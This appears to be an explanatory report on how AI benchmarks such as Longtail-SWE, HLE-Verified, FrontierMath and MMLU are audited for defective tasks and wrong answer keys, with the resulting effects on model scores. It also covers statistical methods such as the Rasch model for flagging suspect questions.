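The engineers then discussed their reviews and agreed on a verdict for every task. They resolved 21 of their 25 disagreements by calling the task defective, usually because one of them had noticed something the other had missed. In the other four cases they rejected the objection, for example because it concerned behaviour that the description didn't ask for. In total, they judged 51 tasks defective and 14 sound.

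So the low kappa arose mostly because the engineers overlooked defects, and they rarely disagreed about what counts as one. Each engineer missed between 7 and 14 of the 51 defective tasks, which is a strong argument for having two reviewers. It also raises doubts about benchmarks such as FrontierOR, where most tasks probably had only one reviewer.

Even two reviewers may not find every defect. Each engineer noticed roughly three-quarters of the confirmed defects that the other found. If they missed defects independently, both would have missed about one in sixteen, which suggests that three or four of the 14 "sound" tasks are also defective. The number would be higher if some defects were hard for everyone to see.

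### How good the judges are

The builders ran the three judges on the same 65 tasks and compared the results with the engineers' final verdicts.

| | Judges rejected | Judges accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defective** | 49 | 2 | 51 |
| **Sound** | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| **Total** | 56 | 9 | 65 |

The judges' precision was 49/56, or 87.5%, and their recall was 49/51, or 96.1%. High scores were easier to reach because most of the sample was defective. A judge that rejected all 65 tasks would have a precision of 51/65, or 78%, and a recall of 100%. The real judges' precision was only nine points higher.

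The judges are more useful than this comparison suggests. The loop would never finish with a judge that rejects everything, so their value depends on which tasks they accept. Of the nine tasks they accepted, two (22%) were defective, compared with 78% of the whole sample. With only nine tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the 22% figure runs from about 3% to 60%.

The judges also rejected half of the sound tasks, seven in all. The builders wanted them to be strict, since a mistaken rejection leads to an unnecessary repair while a mistaken acceptance can put a defective task into the benchmark. But unnecessary repairs use a lot of computing and may introduce new faults. Some of the rejections may have been right if the engineers missed defects.

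The 22% figure doesn't apply to the finished benchmark, because the sample included tasks at earlier stages and the final audit came later. The builders acknowledge that only an independent audit of the released tasks could establish the benchmark's error rate.

### The same solutions under new tests

The builders used the 63 final tasks whose descriptions did not change during repair to measure the effect of the new tests. For each task, they ran both the old and the new tests on three patches by Claude Opus 5.5.

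| | Old tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patches that pass | 29.1% | 67.2% |
| Tasks with at least one passing patch | 36.5% | 77.8% |
| Tasks with three passing patches | 20.6% | 54.0% |

Of the 189 patches, 55 passed the old tests and 127 passed the new ones. The descriptions and patches were identical in both runs, so the tests caused the whole difference. Comparing scores before and after a general revision would not isolate the effect of the tests, because clearer descriptions and new attempts would also change the scores.

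But the higher score doesn't show that the new tests are better, because it could rise either when tests stop rejecting correct patches or when they start accepting wrong ones. If the builders had deleted every test, all 189 patches would have passed. The execution check offers little protection against wrong acceptances, because the only code it requires the tests to reject is the old code.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a useful control for this problem, which Longtail-SWE lacks. A model receives tests that reviewers have flagged as too strict and loosens them as little as possible. For the control, the model is instead told that the tests are fine but that it must loosen exactly one requirement anyway. If scores rose as much after these needless changes as after the real repairs, the rise would not be evidence that the original tests were unfair.

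Some indirect evidence suggests that the new tests still separate good patches from bad ones. The builders repeated the comparison with ten attempts per task by a weaker model, Qwen 3.8 27B, and its pass rate rose from 15.2% to 31.0%. The net gain equalled 54% of the patches that had failed the old tests for Opus 5.5, but only 19% for Qwen. If the new tests were just lax, these shares would probably have been closer. We would expect a gap like this if the old tests had rejected many correct patches, since a stronger model writes more of them. However, a stronger model's wrong patches may also be closer to correct, and lax tests would accept more of those too.

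The best evidence for the new tests would come from reading the patches whose results changed. At least 73 of Opus 5.5's patches went from failing to passing, because the net gain was 72 and the *cardano-ledger* patch went from passing to failing. If an engineer read 30 of these at random and found 28 correct, the case for the new tests would be strong. The builders describe only the *amoc* and *cardano-ledger* examples in detail, but anyone can do this check because they have released all the patches and both sets of tests.

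### FinEvo: one model in every role

*FinEvo* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop to make training tasks about financial spreadsheets. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, writes the tasks, attempts them and reviews the failures. It starts from 11 real financial models and either deletes some calculations or inserts errors. The solver must restore the calculations or correct the errors, and a fixed program compares certain cells with the reference solution.

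Before any attempt, programs test each new version of a task. The reference solution must receive full marks, while the unchanged spreadsheet and a deliberately wrong solution, which serve as negative controls, must receive zero. The wrong solution is a more demanding control than the one in Longtail-SWE, which is the untouched code.

The process produced 110 accepted tasks from 357 versions. The execution checks sent versions back 138 times. In 136 cases, the fault appeared while the programs were building the task or replaying its edits, and in one, during the check of the reference solution. In the remaining case, a negative control showed that the unchanged spreadsheet earned a passing score, so the task could have rewarded a model for doing nothing.

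The review of failed attempts sent back another 20 versions that had passed every execution check. In one, the solver had to divide amounts between categories, but the spreadsheet was missing the ratios and the labels showing which category each ratio belonged to. The reference solution still received full marks because it used the correct ratios. The repair restored the ratios and labels without changing any of the 28 target cells or their formulas.

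The execution checks caused seven times as many returns as the review, but this ratio doesn't measure how well each finds defects, because the checks ran first and caught mostly basic construction errors. The review covered only tasks that had passed them, and only failed attempts at those tasks. When the solver succeeded, the model made the task harder instead of checking whether the success was legitimate.

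FinEvo accepts a task only after the solver has failed it and the same model, acting as reviewer, has attributed the failure to the solver. A defect the model can't detect will therefore cause the failure and pass the review. In eight of the 110 accepted tasks, the final attempt produced no readable result, so those failures reveal little about the tasks. As a small outside check, Pan and colleagues gave eight randomly chosen tasks to GPT-6, which solved six. Those six are solvable, but the other two could be very hard or defective.

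## HLE-Verified: two experts repair each flawed exam question independently

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), like FinEvo, uses tasks selected because models had failed them, but it is much larger. It has 2,500 questions, 41% of them in mathematics, written by experts in more than a hundred subjects. A language model marks each response by comparing it with the answer key. A test program can't check these questions, so anyone who doubts an answer in the key has to find someone who can solve the question.

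In February 2026, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba published *HLE-Verified*, a repaired version of the exam (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Two groups of experts separately repaired each fixable question. The team also kept a list of 689 questions that its experts could not settle.

### How the original questions got in

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions for HLE. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, and co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted. Each submission needed a question, an answer key and a rationale (a written solution explaining the answer).

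Several models, including GPT-4o and o1, tried each question before the contributor could submit it. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve their questions, and organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set. But many questions were so specialised that the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify the rationales in full.

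The filter counts any answer that differs from the key as the model's mistake. A question with a wrong key almost always gets through, because a model can only match the key by making the same error as the author. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and no model matched any of those keys, all 3,500 would be among the 13,000 questions that passed, an error rate of 27%. The real effect was probably smaller, since one contributor could make several attempts with the same question and the later review caught some errors. The filter also misleads authors who have made a mistake, because they see several leading models miss the key and conclude that the question is hard.

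### The disputed audit of chemistry and biology

Before the release, the organisers had students from top US universities fully solve a sample of 200 questions. They then removed or revised questions with faults like those the students found, and repeated the exercise on another 200. From this they estimated that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions. If that figure comes from 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 10% to 20%. After the release, Scale AI, which built HLE with the Center for AI Safety, offered rewards to people who reported major errors.

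In July 2025, FutureHouse, which develops AI agents for scientific research, published an outside audit of HLE. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), it covered the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. An agent searched the scientific literature for evidence on each answer, and independent experts also took part. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of HLE's answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on how the question was interpreted. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, HLE's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

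HLE's organisers responded with their own review and estimated a disagreement rate of about 18% on a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. Phan and colleagues say the rate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, and they argue that this explains most of the gap. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a crucial source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed.

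The opposite happened in Longtail-SWE, where a second engineer usually found a defect that the first had missed. In HLE, a second expert could also show that an answer the first had rejected was correct. The two cases suggest that a single reviewer can underestimate the error rate in one field and overestimate it in another.

The organisers also point out that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory experience and don't appear in the literature. That is a fair objection to an audit based on published papers, but it also means that outsiders can't confirm those answers, which makes them a weak basis for marking a model wrong. The organisers' own process had the same weakness, because they discussed each flagged error with the question's author until everyone agreed.

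### Stage I: which questions can stay as they are

Zhai and colleagues divide each question into the question text, the answer key and the rationale. A question passes the first stage if the text is clear and complete enough to determine the answer, and the key is correct, including its units and format. The rationale doesn't affect a model's grade, so the experts treat it as a clue. For example, if it gives a different answer from the key, at least one of them must be wrong.

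Outside experts first judge each component. Several leading models then attempt the question, with eight samples, and another model compares their answers with the key, allowing for rounding and for equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2. Finally, internal reviewers weigh the evidence and decide. If strong models all fail a question, the reviewers may send it back to an expert, but the models' results can't override a person's judgment. Agreement among the models isn't treated as proof that the key is right.

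In the first version of the dataset, 641 questions passed unchanged. A later revision raised this to 668, or 27% of HLE. The other 73% aren't all wrong, because the experts passed a question only if they had positive evidence that its text and answer key were correct. Even among the questions that did not pass, they judged most of the texts and keys valid.

### Stage II: two repairs and a decision

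The second stage is for questions with faults that experts can fix without changing what the question tests:

1. Two outside teams repair the question independently. Each corrects the text first, then the rationale and then the key, with a note on every change. If a repair would change the purpose of the question, the team marks it as unrepairable.
2. Models suggest further repairs and audit the results. The audit prompt asks whether the text is clear and sufficient, whether the key is correct and whether the rationale leads to it. It instructs the model to answer "false" when in doubt.
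3. Internal experts choose one of the repairs or combine them, with as few edits as possible.

A simple calculation shows the benefit of a second team. Suppose each team gets 20% of questions wrong, independently of the other, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer a quarter of the time. They then agree on the right answer for 64% of questions and on a wrong one for 1%, so only about 1.5% of the agreed answers are wrong. The internal experts can focus on the remaining 35%, where the teams disagree. With a single team, 20% of the answers would be wrong, and the experts would have no second answer to help them find the errors.

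The real benefit is probably smaller, because both teams start from the same question text, answer key and rationale, and a persuasive rationale can mislead both. The blind re-solving in SWE-Bench Pro V2 avoided this problem. Zhai and colleagues don't report how often the two teams reached the same answer, which would have been the most useful figure for judging this step.

HLE-Verified reported 1,170 revised questions in its first version and 1,143 in the later revision. These totals overstate how flawed HLE was as a test, because the experts changed the question text or answer key in only 624 questions, 25% of the benchmark. In the others, more than 500, they corrected only the rationale, which models don't see and which doesn't affect scores.

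### The rule for leaving a question uncertain

The remaining 689 questions, or 28%, are in the uncertain set. A question goes there if settling it would require at least one of the following:

- an assumption that isn't standard in the field;
- an authoritative outside source that the team doesn't have;
- an end to a disagreement that the experts could not resolve;
- knowledge beyond the expertise of the people involved.

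Each of these questions has one label for the source of the uncertainty and another for the kind of specialist who might resolve it. This is more useful than deleting the questions, because a physicist who wants to help can find the ones that need a physicist, and anyone computing a score can decide whether to include the uncertain questions.

The labels matter because the questions in this set are uncertain for different reasons. Specialists disagree about some of them, which may never have a defensible key, while for others the team lacked the right specialist. Zhai and colleagues concentrated their repairs on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they considered answers easier to verify. Among the questions that failed Stage I, experts confirmed only about 30–35% of the keys in physics, engineering, the humanities and the "other" category, and left a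 large share undecided. Having more historians and engineers on the team would probably resolve some of these cases.

In biology and medicine, by contrast, the experts were seldom uncertain, and they judged roughly 35–40% of the keys wrong among the questions that had not passed Stage I. If biology questions passed Stage I at the average rate, that is about 27% of all biology keys, close to FutureHouse's figure and well above the organisers' 18%. This partly supports the outside audit, although the Alibaba team may have been too quick to settle questions on which other specialists would disagree.

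### A repaired question about a protein

One chemistry question concerns a complex of three identical protein molecules and three lipids, the fatty molecules that make up cell membranes. The masses should satisfy a simple equation, in daltons (Da), the unit chemists use for the mass of molecules:

3 × protein + 3 × lipid = 101,553.

Because some of the masses in the original question were wrong, no combination of proteins and lipids added up to the total, and the question had no solution. The experts recorded a factual error in the question text and a related error in the rationale.

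The repaired version uses a lipid mass of 1,501 Da. Three lipids then weigh 4,503 Da, which leaves 97,050 Da for the three proteins, or 32,350 Da each. A mass of 1,501 Da matches cardiolipin, so a chemist can now identify the lipid from the numbers. The experts recorded no fault in the answer key, so a model could have passed the original question by guessing what the author meant, and might have failed if it detected the contradiction.

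### Nineteen kinds of fault

Zhai and colleagues sort the faults into 19 categories: five for the question text, ten for the rationale and four for the answer key. The question text can be ambiguous, contain a false fact, omit necessary information, rest on invalid theory, or have formatting errors that change its meaning. The rationale categories include missing assumptions, circular reasoning and rules applied where they don't hold. The answer key can be incorrect, incomplete, too vague to check or badly formatted.

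HLE-Verified reports the percentage of faults in each category but not the number. The table shows the most common fault category for each subject and component, with its share of the faults found in that component.

| Subject | Question text | Rationale | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Formatting (40%) | Missing information (40%) | Incorrect (89%) |
| Physics | Missing information (57%) | Missing information (43%) | Incorrect (80%) |
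| Chemistry | Formatting (58%) | Formatting (41%) | Incorrect (69%) |
| Biology and medicine | Factual error (33%) | Missing information (42%) | Incorrect (97%) |
| Computer science | Formatting (92%) | Formatting (63%) | Incorrect (78%) |

Across all subjects, about 90% of the faults in answer keys are plainly incorrect answers. Question texts have far fewer faults, so some of their percentages may be based on very few cases. For instance, the 57% for physics could be four faults out of seven, and the 92% for computer science could be 12 out of 13.

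In one medical question, a patient has lost the function of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The original answer key listed the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem, as the site of the damage. The experts changed this to the midbrain, where the nerve originates. A well-trained model would have answered "midbrain" and been marked wrong under the original key.

### Scores on the repaired questions

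Zhai and colleagues tested seven models released in 2025 and early 2026, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. Each model answered every question five times. The results cover only questions without images, including 572 of the 624 questions whose text or answer key was changed.

| Model (release year) | Repaired questions: before → after | All questions: before → after | Unchanged questions (estimate) |
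|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 19.0% → 48.9% | 40.4% → 48.2% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 20.0% → 50.2% | 39.0% → 46.8% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 14.4% → 52.5% | 33.4% → 43.3% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 14.2% → 48.2% | 30.0% → 38.8% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking (2026) | 14.2% → 48.5% | 30.0% → 38.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 7.9% → 47.5% | 24.9% → 36.4% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (2025) | 8.3% → 43.1% | 19.9% → 29.0% | 24% |

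The last column is a calculation from the published scores. About 14% of HLE's questions need an image, which leaves roughly 2,150 without one. If 572 of these changed, about 1,578 did not, and Gemini 3 Pro's original score on those was (2,150 × 40.4 − 572 × 19.0)/1,578, or about 48%.

Repairs raised scores by 30 to 40 points on the affected questions and by 8 to 12 points overall. The models' ranking barely changed. Alibaba also develops Qwen, so it had an interest in the outcome, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained no more than its competitors. Its original scores match those of Claude Opus 4.5 exactly on both sets, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

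The overall scores appear to include the uncertain questions. For most models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the repaired questions. This is close to what we would expect if the scores cover all 2,150 questions, since the 572 repaired questions are about 27% of that total. Without the uncertain questions, the repaired ones would make up well over a third of the set. A score on the full version of HLE-Verified therefore depends on hundreds of questions that the team could not verify.

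All seven models also score higher on the repaired questions than on the unchanged ones. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, scores 43% on the repaired questions and about 24% on the unchanged ones. The gap between the best and worst models is smaller on the repaired questions, at 9 points compared with about 24.

At least two harmless explanations are possible. Experts can correct an answer key only if they can solve the question, so the hardest questions may have ended up in the uncertain set. That set is part of the unchanged group, and any wrong keys in it would lower every model's score.

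A third, more serious possibility is that the model that proposes repairs influenced the experts. It is given earlier models' answers, so some of the new answer keys may simply be the answers that models tend to give. Scores would then rise even if those answers were wrong. Separate scores for the 668 verified questions would help distinguish these explanations, but a better test would be to have new experts re-solve some of the repaired questions blind.

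### Why confidence rarely reveals a wrong key

Models taking HLE state how confident they are in each answer, and the calibration error measures how far their confidence is from their accuracy. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 70 to 28. Zhai and colleagues present this as a further benefit of the repairs.

The fall in calibration error mostly reflects the rise in measured accuracy. A model with 85% stated confidence and 20% measured accuracy has a gap of 65 points. If new answer keys raise its accuracy to 50%, the gap shrinks to 35 points even if its answers and confidence stay the same. For all seven models, the fall in calibration error is within about three points of the rise in accuracy.

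The team also compared the models' confidence before and after repairs to faulty question texts. Average confidence on these questions rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model, but hardly changed across the full set. Low confidence may therefore help find questions with missing or contradictory information. But it can't reveal a wrong answer key, because the model never sees the key, and wrong keys seem to be the more common problem.

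### Repairs that may change the question

One computer science repair shows how hard it can be to preserve a question's purpose. The question is about speculative decoding, a way to make a language model generate text faster. A small "draft" model proposes the next word, and the large "target" model accepts it with probability

*r* = min(1, *P*target/*P*draft),

where each *P* is the probability that the model gives to that word. The question asks what acceptance rate to expect in a sanity check that uses the same model in both roles.

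The original answer was slightly less than 1. Its author reasoned that a graphics processor uses different routines for the two roles, which round numbers differently. The experts said this confused theory with engineering and changed the answer to exactly 1, because identical models give identical probabilities.

Both answers are defensible. If rounding makes the draft probability 0.500001 and the target probability 0.5, the acceptance rate for that word is 0.999998. The formula caps the rate at 1, so rounding can lower the average but can't raise it. An engineer who ran the check on real hardware could well see a rate just below 1, and HLE's organisers had invited questions based on practical experience. The new key may have turned a question about a subtle practical effect into one that anybody who knows the formula can answer.

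The experts recorded faults in the answer key and the rationale but none in the question text. Adding "ignoring rounding errors" to the text would have justified the new key, and adding "on a real graphics processor" might have justified the old one. Without either phrase, the question probably belongs in the uncertain set.

Zhai and colleagues defend strict exclusion by arguing that a flawed question distorts scores, while leaving out a good one mainly reduces coverage. This is reasonable for a single question, but the uncertain questions are concentrated in physics, engineering and history. Removing them would therefore benefit a model that is strong in mathematics, even if every remaining answer key were correct.

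HLE's organisers have announced HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to update with corrections and new questions. Regular updates would let specialists settle some of the uncertain cases, but would also make scores from different dates harder to compare unless developers state which version they used and retest older models.

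## FrontierMath and MMLU: models that disagree with the answer key

For HLE-Verified, experts checked the questions one by one, which is slow and expensive. A cheaper method uses answers that models have already given. Auditors look for questions where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, or where strong models fail and weaker ones pass. A person then checks the key only for those questions.

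Agreement between models is informative because a problem usually has many possible wrong answers. If the answer is a ten-digit number, three models that make unrelated mistakes will almost never arrive at the same one. On a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, three models that each pick a wrong option at random will all pick the same one one time in nine. Models also learn from similar data and can make the same mistake as a result, so their agreement is a reason to check the key but doesn't prove the key wrong.

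The precision of these flags also depends on how many keys are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong. The models all give the right answer on 30 of those 50 questions and all make the same mistake on 10 of the other 950. That produces 40 flags, of which 30 (75%) are correct. If only five keys were wrong and the models agreed at the same rates, there would be about three correct flags and ten false ones.

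### FrontierMath's early error estimate

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, from the research group Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. Tiers 1–3 run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 consists of small research projects. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a large integer or an exact expression, which is compared with the answer key.

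When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had fatally ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key or a faulty checking program. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that, by October 2025, the organization knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%.

In the same article, Epoch AI estimated how many problems in Tiers 1–3 the models of the time could solve with enough attempts. GPT-5 attempted every problem 32 times. The share it had solved at least once rose from 29% after one run to 46% after 32, and each doubling of the runs added less than the one before. It then made 100 more attempts at each of ten unsolved problems and solved none of them. Across all the runs Epoch AI had collected, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems (57%) at least once. After allowing for errors in 10% of problems, Epoch AI concluded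 that these models probably could not solve about 20%, even with more attempts.

A wrong key produces the same plateau, because a correct answer is marked wrong on every attempt. The later revision found errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, and the share that no model had solved was also 43%. The two groups probably overlap a great deal, though they are unlikely to match exactly. The repeated attempts could have helped separate hard problems from faulty ones. If GPT-5 returned the same number in most of its 132 attempts at a problem, the key deserved a check, whereas a different number almost every time probably meant that the problem was too hard for it.

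### From two faulty problems to 147

*New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch AI found two faulty Tier 4 problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one fault was in the grading program, so Epoch AI regraded the existing answers. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch AI re-ran every model that had scored over 10% on the tier. GPT-5.2 Pro gained credit for both problems, which added about four percentage points to its score on the tier's 48 private problems.

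On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after "a thorough human review". The second version appeared on 12 June. The table uses the counts in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
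|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 42.7% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38.0% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42.0% |

The total of 147 faulty problems is six times what the original estimate implied. It is also higher than the third of problems flagged in May, although human review normally lowers the count because reviewers reject some flags. The reviewers may have found errors the first pass missed, or the final figure may include milder faults than the "fatal" ones announced in May. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical", which suggests many were single slips that made the stored answer wrong.

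The new version came out 32 days after the notice. To re-solve all 147 problems from scratch in that time, reviewers would have had to finish between four and five a day, and a single problem can take a specialist days. A large team could have done this, but it seems more likely that the reviewers mostly checked the step where a model's solution first differed from the author's.

### Scores before and after the revision

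Epoch AI found that all scores were higher on the revised problems and that the ranking of models was similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro had set a record on the old version with 50% and 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Because these are different models, the gap reflects both the repairs and progress in AI.

One system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, has a score on both versions of Tier 4. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system, a group of agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 23 of the 48 private problems (48%) in the old version. The abvx blog post *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall* gives the system's score on the new version as about 75.6%, which corresponds to 31 of the 41 remaining private problems.

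The simple model of scores predicts this rise. If every answer to the 38% of Tier 4 problems with errors had been marked wrong, the system's true ability would be 0.48/0.62, or about 77%, which is very close to the new score. Nearly every correct answer to those problems had therefore probably been marked wrong. A lucky guess could pass a broken task in SWE-Bench Pro, but a correct number can't match an answer key that contains a different one.

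### A thinly documented review, and a better-documented one

Epoch AI has published little about how the review worked. Its changelog gives the number of corrected and removed problems, but not the types of error, how many flags the reviewers rejected, or how often the corrected answers matched the models' answers. The blog abvx mentions lost minus signs, off-by-one counts, and correct solutions copied wrongly into the checking code. It also says that GPT-5.5 reportedly found many of the errors, but cites no source for any of this.

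The missing details matter because OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5, funded the benchmark and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. If GPT-5.5's answers became the new answer key without a thorough check, OpenAI's models would have an advantage. Any such advantage was probably small, since an Anthropic model came first on the revised problems.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller but more fully documented project, in which 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions whose answers are hard to guess. Five models attempted each question before its author could submit it, and the organisers accepted it only if at most three succeeded. The author then had to write a full solution, and in several cases this revealed a mistake in the original answer.

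After the workshop, a language model reviewed every submission and flagged 16 possible mathematical issues. The organisers raised these with the authors, who revised the text of 12 questions, and three questions were removed from the benchmark. During the later test runs, the authors corrected four more answers. Three of the new answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's. The fourth differed from both the old key and the model's answer, so the model's answer was wrong but still helped reveal an error in the key.

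By September 2026, at least one model had matched the key on 99 of the 100 questions. For an answer that is hard to guess, a match is good evidence that the key is correct, because the model and the author would otherwise have to make the same mistake. A match is weaker evidence for the three keys that authors changed to match a model's answer.

### Twelve models against MMLU's answer key

MMLU is a much older and easier benchmark, with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study of 5,406 of these questions, which Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder posted on 1 December 2026. They tested 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same option, and it differed from the answer key.

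Yue and Vance resolved 34 of these disputes using MMLU-Redux, an earlier review in which experts had corrected the key. They examined the other 35 questions themselves, found 29 more wrong keys and left six questions unresolved. The key was therefore wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. In one of the other two cases no option was fully correct, and in the other the experts chose an option that differed from both the key and the models' answer.

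One question is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when the country imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. If a household pays $1,000 for the system, consumption rises by $1,000 and net exports fall by $1,000, so GDP doesn't change and the models' answer is correct.

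Even if the key is correct on all six unresolved questions, the flags' precision is 63/69, or 91%. The 34 cases from MMLU-Redux are stronger evidence because other experts reached those verdicts in a separate review. A reviewer who knows that 12 models chose option B may find it harder to judge the question neutrally.

Recall was much lower. Of the 85 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected in this set, the 12 models unanimously opposed only 34, or 40%. This is partly because all 12 had to agree. If each model independently gave the right answer 95% of the time, all 12 would be right on only 54% of the questions with a wrong key.

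### Questions that every model fails

Even when every model disagrees with the answer key, the key may not be plainly wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit of medical questions that twelve models had answered. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, saw neither the models' answers nor how many had been right. It chose its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, then examined every question the auditor had flagged.

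Of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed, 65 (61%) still had a flag after the second review. Only 18 of those had a wrong key, while 24 were ambiguous or flawed, 22 had another equally defensible option, and one had an outdated key. The auditor flagged none of the 60 randomly chosen questions that every model had answered correctly. Where at least eight models had agreed on an answer against the key, 59 of 94 questions still had a flag, a clearly lower rate than in the MMLU study. Clinical questions often ask for the best of several reasonable treatments, so a group of models can prefer a different option without the key being wrong.

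Questions that every model fails can have a bad official answer even when the models disagree with each other. *Hard or Mislabeled?* examines questions about photographs that ten people had each answered. At most three of the ten had given the official answer on 13% of all questions, but this rose to 53% among questions that every model failed. One official answer was "london traveler", where the models answered "tourist". Another was "photoshop", which only one of the ten people had given, while the models variously answered "camouflage", "genetics" and "zebra". Even someone who understands the picture is unlikely to give such an unusual answer.

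### Flags from patterns of right and wrong answers

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, flag questions using only a table that records whether each model passed each question.

Benchmarks usually report a model's average score as if it summed up the model's performance. Truong and colleagues take this practice literally and assume that the total score contains all the information the results hold about a model's ability. With the further assumption that results on different questions are independent once we know a model's ability, they show that the chance of model *i* passing question *j* must be

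*P*ᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − *z*ⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the ability of the model and *z*ⱼ is the difficulty of the question. This is the Rasch model, which researchers have long used to analyse exams for people. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If its ability is two units higher, the chance is 88%.

Under this formula, a more able model always has a better chance on every question. Success on one question should therefore never go with failure on another across many models, apart from random noise. The method looks for questions that break this rule, using three statistics:

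- **Item-total correlation** is the correlation between passing the question and the total score.
- **Average tetrachoric correlation** compares the question with every other question in turn. It treats each pass or fail as the visible result of a hidden continuous performance, and estimates how closely the hidden performances on two questions are related.
- **The scalability coefficient** adds up the question's covariances with all the others and compares the sum with what chance variation would produce.

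In an invented example, five models have total scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. On a normal question, the best three pass and the other two fail, which gives an item-total correlation of 0.87. On another question, the key contains a common mistake. The best three models avoid the mistake and are marked wrong, while the other two make it and are marked right. The correlation is −0.87, so the method puts this question near the top of the list for review.

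Truong and colleagues first tested the statistics on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of the 997 questions as invalid. All three statistics flagged these faster than simpler measures of disagreement between models, but each missed some that the others flagged. An expert who reviewed the flagged questions also found 16 invalid ones that the earlier reviewers had missed.

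They then ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by average tetrachoric correlation and had people review the 50 most suspicious in each. Precision reached 84% (42 of 50) on the best benchmark. The reviewers included two medical professionals, a native Thai speaker and a psychologist who specialises in mathematics tests, but for some general-knowledge questions the check relied on public sources such as Wikipedia. Because reviewers saw only the top 50, these figures don't measure recall.

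Many flags concerned the program that marks the answers. In one GSM8K question, Peter buys 20 popsicles at $0.25 and four ice cream bars at $0.50, so he pays $7. The program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", the form the question uses for prices. Faults like this can affect one model's score much more than another's. After a revision of GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place, a far larger change than the repairs to FrontierMath or HLE caused.

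Truong and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 GSM8K questions. People judged about 30 of them invalid, nearly all because of the marking program, and the paper gives o1's precision as 98%. That figure is probably the share of all 100 verdicts that were right. It can't be precision in the usual sense, because a single false flag alongside 30 correct ones would already lower precision to 97%.

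### When one ability isn't enough

The Rasch model can fail because language models have several abilities. In a benchmark with 95 algebra questions and five on Thai grammar, models trained mainly on Thai text could pass the grammar questions but have low totals because they are weak at algebra. All five grammar questions would then look suspicious even if their keys were correct. Truong and colleagues show mathematically that negative correlations can appear between sound questions that draw on different skills, but not if the skills tend to rise together and none of them hurts performance.

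A widespread fault causes the opposite problem. If half of a benchmark's questions reject answers with decimal places, the total score partly measures how a model writes numbers. The faulty questions will correlate well with each other and with the total score, and a few sound questions may look odd instead.

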